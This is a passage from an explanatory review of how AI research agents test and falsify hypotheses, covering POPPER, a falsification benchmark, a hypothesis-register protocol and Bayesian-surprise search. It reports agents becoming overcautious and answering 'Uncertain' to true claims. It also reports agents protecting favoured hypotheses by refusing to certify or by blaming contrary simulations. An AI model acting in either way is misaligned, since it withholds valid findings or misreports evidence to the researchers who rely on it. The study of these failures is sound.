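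POPPER's tests are mostly of the second kind. For GRAP2, the design agent would have counted either a positive or a negative correlation as support. All these tests are positive tests in Klayman and Ha's sense. They can still fail, but a failure has little effect. The worst possible result halves the product, while a good one can multiply it by 20 or more, and after a failure the design agent proposes another test.

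POPPER also has no separate verdict for refuted hypotheses. Its final step instructs a language model to label a hypothesis false whenever the tests haven't rejected the null hypothesis. POPPER accepts only about 60% of true hypotheses, so it labels the rest false merely because it didn't find enough evidence for them.

One reply is that a hypothesis like "ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how large the effect is or where it occurs. Like "There is a black swan somewhere", it can survive any number of failed searches, so it is reasonable to look for evidence against "no effect" instead. Huang and colleagues could also argue that their tests are severe, as Popper wanted, meaning that a false hypothesis would seldom pass them. POPPER's 10% error rate is some evidence for this.

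But this error rate comes from shuffled data, in which a gene has no relationship with anything. Meehl worried about false theories whose predictions come true for some other reason. For example, two genes may both be active in immune tissue without either one regulating the other. POPPER's last test of GRAP2 shows how common this could be. In that test, 5.6% of randomly chosen genes correlated with the interleukin-2 gene at least as strongly as GRAP2 did, and few of them are likely to regulate it. Comparing a gene with random genes is a much better test than checking whether its correlation is zero, and POPPER would be more convincing if it required such comparisons from the start.

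### What happens when agents attack the claim itself?

Some researchers want agents to follow Popper's recommendation more literally. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes a "falsification-first standard" for claims that agents help produce without new experiments. Agents would have to search for ways the claim could fail instead of building the best case for it.

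The reason is that agents make it easy to analyse the same data in many ways. If an agent tries 50 analyses of data that contain no real effect, two or three will probably be significant at the 5% level, and a reader who sees only those will be misled. The proposal is an argument for the standard, not a test of it, but other researchers have tried similar ideas.

*AIGS* (2024) describes an early research system with an agent dedicated to falsification. On a scale from 0 to 2, human judges gave the agent's falsification work an average of 1.80 for importance but only 0.95 for correctness. They gave published conference papers full marks for both. The agent could pick questions worth checking, but often failed to check them properly.

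The benchmark *Propose, Critique, Falsify* shows that suspicion can do harm even with newer models. It covers biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements about whether an idea is new. In each case, several agents propose, criticise and try to falsify claims before giving a verdict. The aim was to lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

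Across five language models, this procedure greatly increased the number of true claims that the agents failed to accept, because they often answered "Uncertain". If 40 out of 100 claims are true, agents that always answer "Uncertain" accept no false claims but miss all 40 true ones. Their false discovery rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, as it was in many of the benchmark's conditions.

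Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became more cautious, but GPT-5.4 called nearly all the claims valid, and 75% of those it accepted were false. Having a model repeatedly revise its own work raised the false discovery rate for every model tested. Because the same instructions can make one model more cautious and another less so, a designer has to measure how often the model they plan to use accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones.

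A model may also lack the skill to refute a claim. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha (2025) gave models incorrect programs from coding competitions and asked for an input that would make each one fail. The best models at the time found one for fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by their ratings, they could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch.

A computer can confirm this kind of refutation by running the program on the input, just as a theorem checker can confirm a mathematical proof. Scientists studying the physical world seldom have such a check. *RSI for Science* points out that they have to rely on tests that are noisy, slow and expensive, and that sometimes destroy the sample. A research agent that appears to have refuted a hypothesis may therefore need to repeat the test before anyone can tell whether the refutation is correct.

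### Making agents write down what they believe

If agents overlook evidence because nothing makes them respond to it, a designer could require a response. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) does this with a system called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent has to register each hypothesis with a probability, and can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving a reason. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. The system keeps every entry, so the agent can't change its record without leaving a trace.

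Takahara and Mizoguchi had agents work out which crystal structures a computer model of atoms predicts for various compounds, and why. In one run, an agent gave a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on how electrons are arranged. After its tests, the probability fell to 0.14, so the agent declared the explanation refuted. It then proposed a revised version, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 and became part of the final answer.

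They also compared this system with an agent that made plans but had no register of hypotheses, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its relevant steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This is less informative than it sounds, because only the new system had a tool for updating beliefs. The comparison shows that agents will use the register, but it doesn't show that they reach better answers with it.

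The register also doesn't ensure that the tests are hard to pass. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely enough. If its probabilities were accurate, about one in five hypotheses starting at 0.8 should have been false.

An agent can still protect a favourite hypothesis. It sets the new probability itself, and evidence from a calculation has no effect unless the agent certifies the result as trustworthy. The agent that blamed its simulation and kept the isopropyl ester could have done the same here by refusing to certify the simulation. But the refusal would be on record, where a person or another program could question it.

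Weaker models had trouble with the system. GPT-5.5 reached a decision on all its hypotheses, while GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% unresolved. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of them.

### Looking for surprises

Recorded beliefs can also help an agent choose what to test. AutoDiscovery, a system from 2025, asks a language model how probable a hypothesis is before and after it sees the evidence. The size of the change is called Bayesian surprise, and the system steers its search towards hypotheses that produce a lot of it. If a probability moves from p to q, the standard measure in bits is:

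Surprise = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

If an agent's belief in a hypothesis falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the surprise is 1.65 bits, the same as for a rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 gives only 0.05 bits. An agent that seeks surprise therefore has no reason to prefer refutation to confirmation, but it has reason to avoid tests that would only make it slightly surer of what it already believes. A test's expected surprise equals its expected information gain.

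The original system didn't update the model's beliefs between hypotheses, so it could count much the same discovery as surprising repeatedly. When researchers let the model consult its earlier findings first, 37.5% of the surprises proved spurious. They then changed the search to avoid these and to try more varied hypotheses, which increased total surprise by about 31% across five fields, even though the model's beliefs kept updating. A higher total doesn't show that more of the discoveries were true, because the score depends on the model's own beliefs and a faulty measurement can also be very surprising.
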